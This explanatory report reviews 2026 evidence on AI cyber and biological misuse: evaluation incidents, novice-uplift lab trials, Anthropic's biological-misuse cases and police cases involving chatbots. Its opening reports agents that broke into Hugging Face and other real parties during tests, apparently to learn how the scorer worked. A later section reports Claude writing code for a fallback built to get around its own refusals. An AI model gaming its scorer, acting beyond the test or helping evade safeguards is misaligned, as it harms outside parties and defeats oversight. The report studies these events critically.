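In 2026, some AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) acted against real organisations and people, not just simulated ones, while developers or evaluators were training or testing them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His own count is over 80, but it is a personal tally in an opinion piece.

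The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Automatic scoring makes cyber tests cheap to run and easy to repeat, but here it apparently led the agents to act outside the test.

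In Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. AISI also had an incident, in which agents took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluations.

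These events are strong evidence of capability, but they don't give a success rate, because developers disclosed the cases in which agents reached someone but not how many runs there were in which agents failed or never tried. The cases also vary a lot in difficulty. For example, one event listed by TechRadar is a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which is alarming but takes no hacking skill.

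However, these events show unusually clearly that AI systems can cause harm that would not otherwise have happened. When an agent breaks into a company that no human intended to attack, there is no human attacker who might have done it anyway. The harm in these events came from careless testing rather than misuse.

### Tests compared with recorded attacks

AI cyber abilities do not always appear in tests before they appear in crimes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's reports in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign followed in September 2025, but no model finished the test The Last Ones until April 2026.

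The attackers could succeed earlier because they didn't need a model that could do everything. They chose the targets, stepped in at important moments and could move on when a victim proved too difficult. A model tested on a range must complete a whole attack on one particular network without help, so a model that fails may still be useful to a criminal.

Other abilities appeared in tests first. Models completed a long attack without human help in AISI's ranges, whereas people directed or approved the main steps in GTG-1002. No recorded attack clearly matches the original research that the Astra models did in Zero Energy. The closest is probably the search for unknown software flaws by the group that included two undergraduates. That search produced only "possible" finds.

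Many attacks are less advanced than this. Most ransomware incidents result from poor basic security rather than sophisticated techniques, according to NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, which predates these models. The ranges also begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, and few of the banned Claude users in Guru and colleagues' sample reached that stage.

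The ranges still give some warning of what attackers will be able to do with models that nobody monitors. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, and that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

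Haigh uses a shorter gap of 4–6 months to predict that open-weight models will match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. That may well happen, but Astra is a further jump after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned in July that its measurements of the gap did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those two models' jumps.

Developers also use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, for example, includes a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets given only a high-level desired goal". Zero Energy comes close to that description, but whether a network without a security team counts as hardened is a matter of judgement. Jackson and colleagues object that many such thresholds rest only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence about real attacks. They propose combining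 test results with data on attackers and victims in a Bayesian network, a statistical model that links the probabilities of separate events and updates them as evidence arrives. Estimating the risk of an intrusion this way would require data on how often defenders stop an AI-assisted attack, which neither AISI's ranges nor published threat reports provide.

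## Trials and benchmarks of AI help with biology

Cyber researchers can test the dangerous act itself on a practice network. A deadly virus grown for a study would be as dangerous as one grown by a terrorist, so biologists test tasks that resemble the dangerous work. The easiest test is to ask a model questions. Some researchers have compared how well beginners answer such questions with and without a model, and a few have had beginners do laboratory work with harmless materials. AI looks most impressive on the questions and least impressive in the laboratory, and much of the argument over biological risk is about why the results differ.

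### Question benchmarks

The best-known benchmark is probably the Virology Capabilities Test, from the American biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting failed experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models score between 55% and 61% without human help.

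The experts averaged only 22%, but the marking is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format used for this and similar benchmarks. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Tossing a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues. The models clearly do better than experts working under those conditions.

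AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for making viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times.

It is much less clear what benchmark scores mean for novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and that people then treat the scores as a guide to how useful a model would be to a novice. A novice might spend days following a bad answer that an expert would probably notice. A written test also can't show whether somebody could physically carry out the advice.

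### The first planning trials

RAND and OpenAI each published a study with human participants in 2024. Hong and colleagues class both as studies of written planning and information retrieval, which required no laboratory work. Both belong to an early round of trials that, according to Bengio and colleagues, found little or no effect.

Anthropic then ran its own planning trials for the models it released in 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in these trials as "notable" and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. With so few people, even a large difference can be due to chance. For example, if four of five people with AI succeed and only one of five without it does, the difference is not statistically significant.

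### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 57 people who had little or no experience of biological experiments. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4. They had up to an hour and a half for most of the multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest exercise.

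Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The abstract describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is a mistake, though it doesn't change the conclusion. The body of the paper reports the interval as one for an odds ratio, which is different from the ratio of two accuracies.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If $p_0$ is accuracy without AI and $p_1$ is accuracy with it, then:

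$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0} \qquad\qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Accuracies of 5% without AI and 17% with AI give a risk ratio of 3.4 and an odds ratio of 3.9. The small gap between 3.9 and 4.16 arises because the published accuracies are rounded. Starting from 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, which fits "over 17%", whereas a 4.16-fold rise in accuracy would give 21%.

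Novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, so confusing the two exaggerates the effect only modestly here. The exaggeration can be much larger at higher success rates. If AI raised success from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would be 4, but people would succeed only 1.6 times as often.

The effect is large even at the bottom of the interval, where an odds ratio of 2.63 would put accuracy at about 12%, more than double the rate without AI. The novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it on a similar test about human pathogens.

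Both of the higher scores exceed those of human experts, who scored 22.2% and 31.0%. The comparison favors the novices, though, because they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no AI. It supports the claim that a novice with a model and more time can outscore an expert without a model, but it doesn't show that the model makes the novice an expert.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology benchmark, a model alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants weren't getting the best out of the models, and they found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This somewhat weakens the trial as a measure of what people can do with AI, because a novice can gain a lot on a multiple-choice test by copying the model's answers, but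 copying is less useful when the next step is physical work.

The trial's selection of participants also has weaknesses. Only ten people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered all the short questions. They alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned to one group. This is a sensible way to cancel out differences in ability, but ten people are still a small sample. Most of those doing the written tasks were paid staff, and some participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at using AI than an ordinary beginner. The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one of the longer tasks.

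The only case in which AI didn't help was one of those longer tasks, an exercise on virology design. People with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for the right literature, which a model would have helped with. If they are right, part of the uplift elsewhere came from finding information quickly. But the researchers had also left a required instruction out of the participants' version of the task, so the result is weak evidence.

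Two of the paper's broader conclusions go too far. It states that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" getting past the models' safeguards, but the figure counts everyone whose comments gave no sign of difficulty, which could include people who had difficulty and didn't mention it. The paper also suggests that models may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge", meaning skill that people pick up through practice and can't easily write down. The trial can't show this because it involved no physical laboratory work, and the paper describes how the results carry over to a physical laboratory as an open question.

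### The Active Site trial

The largest study of that question ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and let them use a fully equipped laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or were brief.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off. The internet-only group could search, read forums and watch videos, but software on their devices and on the network blocked AI tools. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using a chatbot. They then worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

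Participants had five tasks: micropipetting (measuring small amounts of liquid accurately), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together these model reverse genetics, a procedure in which a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were proxies that used harmless or low-risk materials and a virus that doesn't cause disease, and the organisers kept them separate so that nobody combined them into a working procedure.

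The organisers told participants what they had to achieve. Participants had to find a method themselves, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and try again when they failed. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success in advance, which stops researchers from picking whichever result looks best afterwards. This measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, but they had no authority over the design.

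| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

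The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but only nine people finished, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79, which would have suggested that AI helped a little. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

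The strongest sign that AI helped was in cell culture, where 69% of participants succeeded with it and 55% without. If AI had no effect, a gap this large or larger in its favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% against 62.5%) and statistically significant.

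That second comparison needs some caution. People who stick with a demanding eight-week study aren't a random selection, so leaving out the others weakens the protection that random assignment gives. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which raises the odds that at least one result looks significant by chance. But AI probably did help people with cell culture, since the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

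The other individual tasks are harder to interpret because they weren't independent. For instance, nobody could start virus production before succeeding at cell culture, so a group that finished cell culture earlier would have more time for virus production, even if the models gave no useful advice on it.

### What the trial could have missed

The team had expected far more people to complete the core tasks. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the AI group. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, respectively.

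With so few successes, the trial had little statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet-only group's completion rate of 6.6%, it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would have meant completion rising to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed the effect even if AI had nearly doubled the number of people who finished. It would have needed around 300 people in each group to detect an effect of that size 80% of the time.

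The trial rules out the effect its planners expected when that effect is expressed as a difference in success rates, but not when it is expressed as a ratio. The planners expected 21.6 more people in every hundred to succeed with AI. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI, which excludes a gain of that size. But the planners' assumptions also implied that people with AI would succeed 2.1 times as often, which is well inside the interval for the risk ratio.

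Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* states that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if a large effect means turning a big share of novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. For biosecurity, the relative increase in how many novices succeed may matter more. If very few untrained people could do the work today, AI that doubled their number would be a serious problem, even if almost every novice still failed.

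Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, so each task provides some information about the others, and it allows for differences in participants' ability. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in that range and about an 85% chance that AI helps at all.

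This is a reasonable best guess, and better than the main result alone, because it uses successes on every task, not just the nine people who completed the three core tasks. But Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing low completion rates, and it leaves about a one-in-seven chance that AI gave no benefit. The upper limit of 2.62 also applies only to the models and novices of mid-2025, and the team warns against using its results as a worst-case estimate.

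The researchers found a more consistent pattern in how far people got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than winning 21 of 22 separate contests, since a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. The pattern still suggests that AI helped people get started, but whether that matters depends on what stopped them later.

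### Wrong advice or lack of practice

Tacit knowledge may explain the disappointing result. A chatbot can describe how to keep cells free of contamination, but a person may need many attempts before they can do it well. Some of what participants reported fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show how to perform each step by hand. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

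The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The trial paper reports this mainly for molecular cloning. The AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the internet-only group but were no quicker to ask for the right ones.

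*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, SecureBio and RAND, November 2026) tried to measure how much each explanation mattered in the cloning task. Participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before doing any laboratory work. In the original data, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those seemed to request the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed. By those numbers, nearly everybody had a good plan, but most failed at the practical work.

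The participants' notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several materials, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

The 77 people in the AI group therefore divide as follows:

| Outcome in the cloning task | People |
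|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original count used all 56 people, which gave a success rate of 21%. The practical work was evidently less of a barrier than it had seemed, and bad planning stopped more people (27) than failure at the bench (17). But those 17 had a workable plan and still didn't succeed in the time they had, so tacit knowledge, or something else about doing the work by hand, remains an obstacle.

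To estimate roughly what better advice might have done, suppose all 60 people who requested materials had a workable plan and 41% of them succeeded. That would be about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% of the internet-only group who actually succeeded. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan despite the models' mistakes may have been more careful or more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with bad plans might have failed in the lab anyway.

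A second gap in the argument is that uplift is a comparison between groups, and these counts cover only the AI group. In the internet-only group, 14 of 76 people succeeded at cloning without any AI advice. If most of that group also had unworkable plans, the task was hard to plan and the models were no worse than a search engine. If most of them had workable plans, the models did harm. The counts of 29 and 12 don't show which was the case.

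SecureBio had already criticized the tacit-knowledge explanation on different grounds. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published nine days earlier, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people use the term for skills that have little in common. They rank these skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, running a whole protocol in the right order takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that grouping these skills together makes several smaller barriers look like one huge one, and that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

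The trial supports the first part of this. Most participants mastered micropipetting, typically within a few days. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher, even though Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

Some of Jia and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. The skills are therefore common, but nearly all of these people had teachers, or at least someone to ask. A lone novice with bad intentions would be more like the participants in the Active Site trial, hardly any of whom completed all three core tasks.

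The most important question is how much skill the simplest route requires. If it needs only basic skills, a novice could learn them in a few months with or without AI, so the lack of uplift in the trial is not very reassuring. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that the work is so easy. He told Hindustan Times that it takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping that a virus comes out. Neither side can easily prove its case in public, because showing in detail that a route is simple would also tell people how to follow it. It may be relevant that SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, and so has some stake in the view that a model's knowledge matters in the laboratory.

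### Newer models

If novices fail mainly because they lack hands-on practice, a more knowledgeable model won't help them much, but if they fail mainly because the models mislead them, uplift should grow as models improve, at least in tasks like cloning that depend on a good plan. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that 2025 models made, and that they cope much better with badly worded questions. This removes one reason for the weak result in 2025. However, this evidence is about the models, and only another trial can show whether novices would do better with them.

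No such trial seems to have appeared, so the best laboratory evidence in late 2026 is still about the models of mid-2025, and even GPT-5 reached the participants only in the last weeks of the study. METR (2026) argues that money isn't the main obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. But the trial also took four people more than a year, and unlike a benchmark, it would have to start again with new volunteers for each new model. METR thinks future trials could be quicker and just as rigorous, now that researchers have learned how to run them.

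Even a trial that found a large effect would not measure the risk of an attack. The Active Site participants had everything they needed in the lab, and none had to carry out the whole process.

Any estimate of how much uplift would add to the risk therefore rests on judgement. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would be twice as high. They expected the risk to rise much less than novices' success, presumably because AI would leave other obstacles in place, such as getting the materials. But forecasters had also expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did, so their outbreak estimate should be given a wide margin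 of error.

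## Signs of biological misuse outside studies

The volunteers in the biology trials had no wish to hurt anyone, so the trials can't show whether people who want a biological weapon are turning to AI. In September 2026, Volz wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that biological misuse had attracted less attention than other AI dangers, partly because past examples generally came from research settings.

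Even the more alarming press stories often describe tests. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) opens with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, listening to a chatbot explain how to plan a massacre. An AI company had hired him to look for that kind of failure before it released the product. His transcript is evidence of capability, but nobody was misusing the model.

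Evidence of biological misuse outside studies comes mainly from five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 and from police investigations. The most important investigation concerns an alleged plot in India to make ricin, a poison found in castor beans.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that people may have misused its platform for biological weapons development. All five cases involve working scientists who got around the company's ban on using Claude in their region.

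| Research | Who was behind it | What Claude contributed | Did the safeguards stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | virologists, with the work planned at a military institute | later editing of research documents | they blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease | a researcher with credible institutional ties | weeks of help with planning, data analysis and editing | only on the stronger models |
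| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | a state-associated laboratory | a complete grant application in about an hour | no |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | a state-supported researcher | help with building both | largely not |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | a researcher in a national programme | help with the research and its progress reports | largely not |

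The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a safety classifier (a program that screens conversations for dangerous content) blocked a request for help with the grant application. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform's developer had added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for a new version of the fallback, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

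The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the resulting documents. The Nightly republished Volz's article with a line above it saying that Anthropic's uncertainty led the company "to shut down the work", but Anthropic can only ban an account and cannot close a laboratory.

Claude's contribution was probably largest in the orthopoxvirus case, where it supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. A scientist would normally need considerable expertise and time to produce these. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how long the application would have taken without Claude, and much work remains between an application and an experiment. A state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities could presumably have written the application anyway.

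Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial, and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Only some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that the work could serve either peaceful or harmful ends, and Anthropic doesn't say exactly how many.

The company says its cases are evidence of state-linked researchers evading its controls to use Claude for dual-use work, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude." Readers of the coverage could easily miss the second point.

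### Why Anthropic could not establish intent

Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals can help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, but someone could also use it to create one. The orthopoxvirus project aimed to identify a gene that helps the virus evade immunity and to show that the virus is weaker without it. Those findings could help people make a virus safer or keep it dangerous.

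Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. Much of their correspondence would have looked innocent, even to an investigator who could read all of it.

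Investigators therefore have to rely on context, such as a military affiliation or an attempt to hide something. How much each clue is worth depends on how often ordinary researchers would produce it too:

$$\frac{P(\text{weapons}\mid\text{clue})}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid\text{clue})}=\frac{P(\text{weapons})}{P(\text{ordinary})}\times\frac{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{weapons})}{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{ordinary})}$$

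Here "weapons" means that a project serves a weapons programme and "ordinary" means that it doesn't. These users disguised their location, but anyone who uses Claude from a blocked region has to get around the block, even for ordinary work such as wheat research. The last fraction is therefore about 1, and the disguised location leaves the odds almost unchanged.

Other clues are more informative, such as the toxin researcher's instruction that Claude keep the identity of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 such projects served a weapons programme and that weapons researchers were five times as likely as others to ask for this. The request would then raise the probability of a weapons programme from 1% to about 5%. An innocent explanation, such as protecting unpublished results, would still be far more likely. Nobody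 knows the real numbers. A company might reasonably ban an account over a 5% chance of helping a weapons programme, but such a ban wouldn't show that the programme existed.

Anthropic didn't have to settle the question, because it could ban the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", though he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties.)

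Other descriptions of the cases were less careful. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. That goes well beyond Anthropic's position, since the company does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Business Standard introduces the cases as attempts at "malicious activity", a phrase Anthropic uses for its threat report as a whole.

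### How safeguards change the evidence

When the classifier blocked the chikungunya application, Anthropic learned that somebody wanted help, but not how much Claude would have added. If the competitor's model later provided that help, the competitor has the record of it.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. The stronger models have classifiers that block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and gave much less uplift than a more capable model would have. The case is encouraging about the safeguards, but it doesn't show how much the best AI could help with bird flu research.

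The other three cases show more of what the models can do, because the classifier allowed most of the work. It did so because the requests didn't closely resemble the development of known weapons. Anthropic's most detailed evidence of uplift therefore comes from the projects least obviously connected to a weapon. A trial can avoid this problem by removing the filters, as the Active Site trial did.

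The trials tested whether AI helps beginners, whereas all five of Anthropic's cases involve trained scientists, some with access to advanced facilities. Anthropic designed its classifier largely to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but it doesn't report how many novices have tried. The five cases therefore provide almost no evidence on whether AI helps beginners. They are more relevant to the worry that AI will save experts time or extend what they can do.

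Safeguards probably also change what users write. The chikungunya researchers' later documents described their changes to the virus as removing functions rather than adding them. This description could be accurate or an attempt to look harmless, and investigators have to consider both possibilities once users know that a filter exists.

### Whether anyone can check the account

In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic had published more "stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is stronger for the biological cases than for the cyber cases in the same report. Several of the cyber cases came with technical traces that outsiders could check, but for the biological cases Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the research techniques.

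Anthropic withheld names because the scientists may have done nothing wrong and identifying them or their laboratories could put them in danger. This is a good reason, particularly since Anthropic can't show that any of the scientists intended harm. It presumably left out the techniques because they could help somebody make a weapon or let specialists recognise the laboratory.

Two outside experts, Weber and the microbiologist Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before publication. Volz doesn't say whether they saw the underlying conversations, without which they could assess the report's reasoning but not verify its facts. Anthropic also shared its findings on the chikungunya case with other AI companies and governments. The company whose model received the rerouted requests could check part of the account against its own records, so a public statement from it would be valuable.

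Anthropic has an interest in making the cases sound serious because it uses them to argue that only verified, trusted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities. But if Anthropic had written the account only to promote that policy, it would probably have left out that Claude helped build a way around its own refusals. It seems reasonable to believe that these conversations took place but remain unsure how dangerous the research was.

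### The ricin case in India

The case in India is almost the reverse, because the authorities allege a clear intention to kill but AI's contribution is unclear. In November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men. According to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) accuses the three of planning to poison people in public places on behalf of Islamic State, and alleges that the doctor turned his home into a secret laboratory for making ricin. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court has yet tested the charges.

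Accounts differ on how far he got. *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, says he was making large quantities. But an official close to the investigation told ThePrint, in *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, that he hadn't finished the process. The official also didn't know how pure the product was or how the men planned to use it.

The claim that AI was involved comes from two sources. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says an investigator told the New York Times that the doctor had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches for guidance. Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) says he used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them, while following detailed instructions from a handler abroad.

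Indago's document is a weak source. The company, which sells software for writing intelligence reports, produced it from news articles in under two hours to show how fast the software works. The company says nobody edited the software's first draft. Alexe (2026) relies on this document in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* when she calls the plot an early example of a would-be poisoner seeking knowledge through AI, so her article adds no independent evidence that he used a chatbot.

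The Hyderabad doctor probably did use ChatGPT, given what the investigator said, but it is much less likely that he needed it. The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor's ricin terror plot* reports that he tried to make ricin from instructions his handler sent over Telegram, a messaging service. He also had a medical degree, and police told Hyderabad Mail that he claimed to have researched ricin for 15 years. ChatGPT had been available for only about three years when police arrested him. Ricin plots also long predate chatbots. Alexe cites an MP-IDSA count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

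Two Hindustan Times accounts of the charges don't mention AI. One, *Bioterror conspiracy case*, reports that investigators were still analysing digital evidence when the agency filed the charges in May 2026. If prosecutors produce the chat logs at trial, the public may learn what the defendant asked ChatGPT and whether it answered. The logs still couldn't show what he would have been able to do with only his handler and a search engine.

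Even a successful ricin attack would be poor evidence about pandemics, because ricin is a poison and can't spread from person to person. The virologist Gustavo Palacios, who doubts that amateurs could make a virus, told the New York Times that AI could become far more dangerous when used by people with technical expertise.

### Other police and court cases

In a much smaller-scale case, North Carolina police arrested a woman in October 2025 on suspicion of trying to poison her husband. According to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*, an officer stated in an affidavit that she had asked ChatGPT about drug combinations and plant poisons, including ricin. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 because they had too little evidence.

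Her husband has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot helped her plan the poisoning. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes the alleged screenshots of her conversations in his complaint. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police. Even if everything in the lawsuit is true, this would be an attempt to poison one person, which is very different from an attack with a biological weapon.

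Police have firmer evidence of AI use in conventional attacks. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that investigators recovered AI chat records in which the main suspect in a fertility clinic bombing researched explosives. The bomb killed him and injured four others. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists several other attacks and plots from 2025 in which suspects consulted AI, including a school stabbing in Finland and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas.

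Investigators evidently look for chatbot records and sometimes find them. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a completed biological attack that AI enabled. This is some evidence that such attacks are very rare or haven't happened, since a mass poisoning or deliberate outbreak would lead to an enormous investigation. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no uplift, because biological attacks were already rare before chatbots. Even if AI had doubled their frequency, a few years without one would not be surprising. A deliberate release could also be mistaken for a natural outbreak. Anthropic raises this possibility for chikungunya because the virus already circulates in nature.

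## Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers can safely try to change people's minds about tax or immigration, so they don't need a proxy task and can recruit the kind of people a campaign would want to reach. The main doubt is how much researchers can learn about the way people normally form political opinions from conversations they are paid to have.

### How a persuasion experiment works

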